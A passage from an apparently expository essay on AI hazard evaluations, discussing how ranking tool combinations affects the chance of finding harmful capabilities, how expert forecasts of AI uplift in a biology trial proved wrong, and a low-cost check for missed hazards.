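The loss is much more serious if the evaluator stops after the top 100. If each hazard independently has a 60% chance of being on the list, the evaluator finds three of the five on average, and all five only 8% of the time. Testing 100 triples chosen at random would find at least one hazard only about 5% of the time.

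Small tests also include no tools beyond the three being tested that could distract the agent or hide the hazard, an advantage the evaluation counts don't reflect. But each safe result clears only one triple.

Some evidence suggests that rankings can help. In Wan and Wang's tests with degraded images and text, testing in an order learned from other models found nearly twice as many of the affected questions as testing in a random order. Such a ranking relies on past failures, so it may do worse on hazards that depend on a new ability.

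Expert judgement can be badly wrong. In a forecasting study that accompanied the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27.0% of people with AI models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12.0% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Growing cells was easier for beginners than expected, while assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder. An evaluator who used those expectations to decide which abilities a harm depends on could have started with the wrong ones.

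Agreement among experts doesn't prove that a ranking is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after participants saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The new evidence may explain some of that convergence, but people can also converge on a mistake.

After testing the top 100, an evaluator can cheaply check for missed hazards by running one more test with one tool from each known triple off and every other tool on. At 20 runs, this test costs about $37 at the leaderboard's average price and $9,500 at the PaperBench price. If the verdict is harmful, the ranking has missed at least one hazard, and the evaluator can decide whether to pay for the rest of the search.
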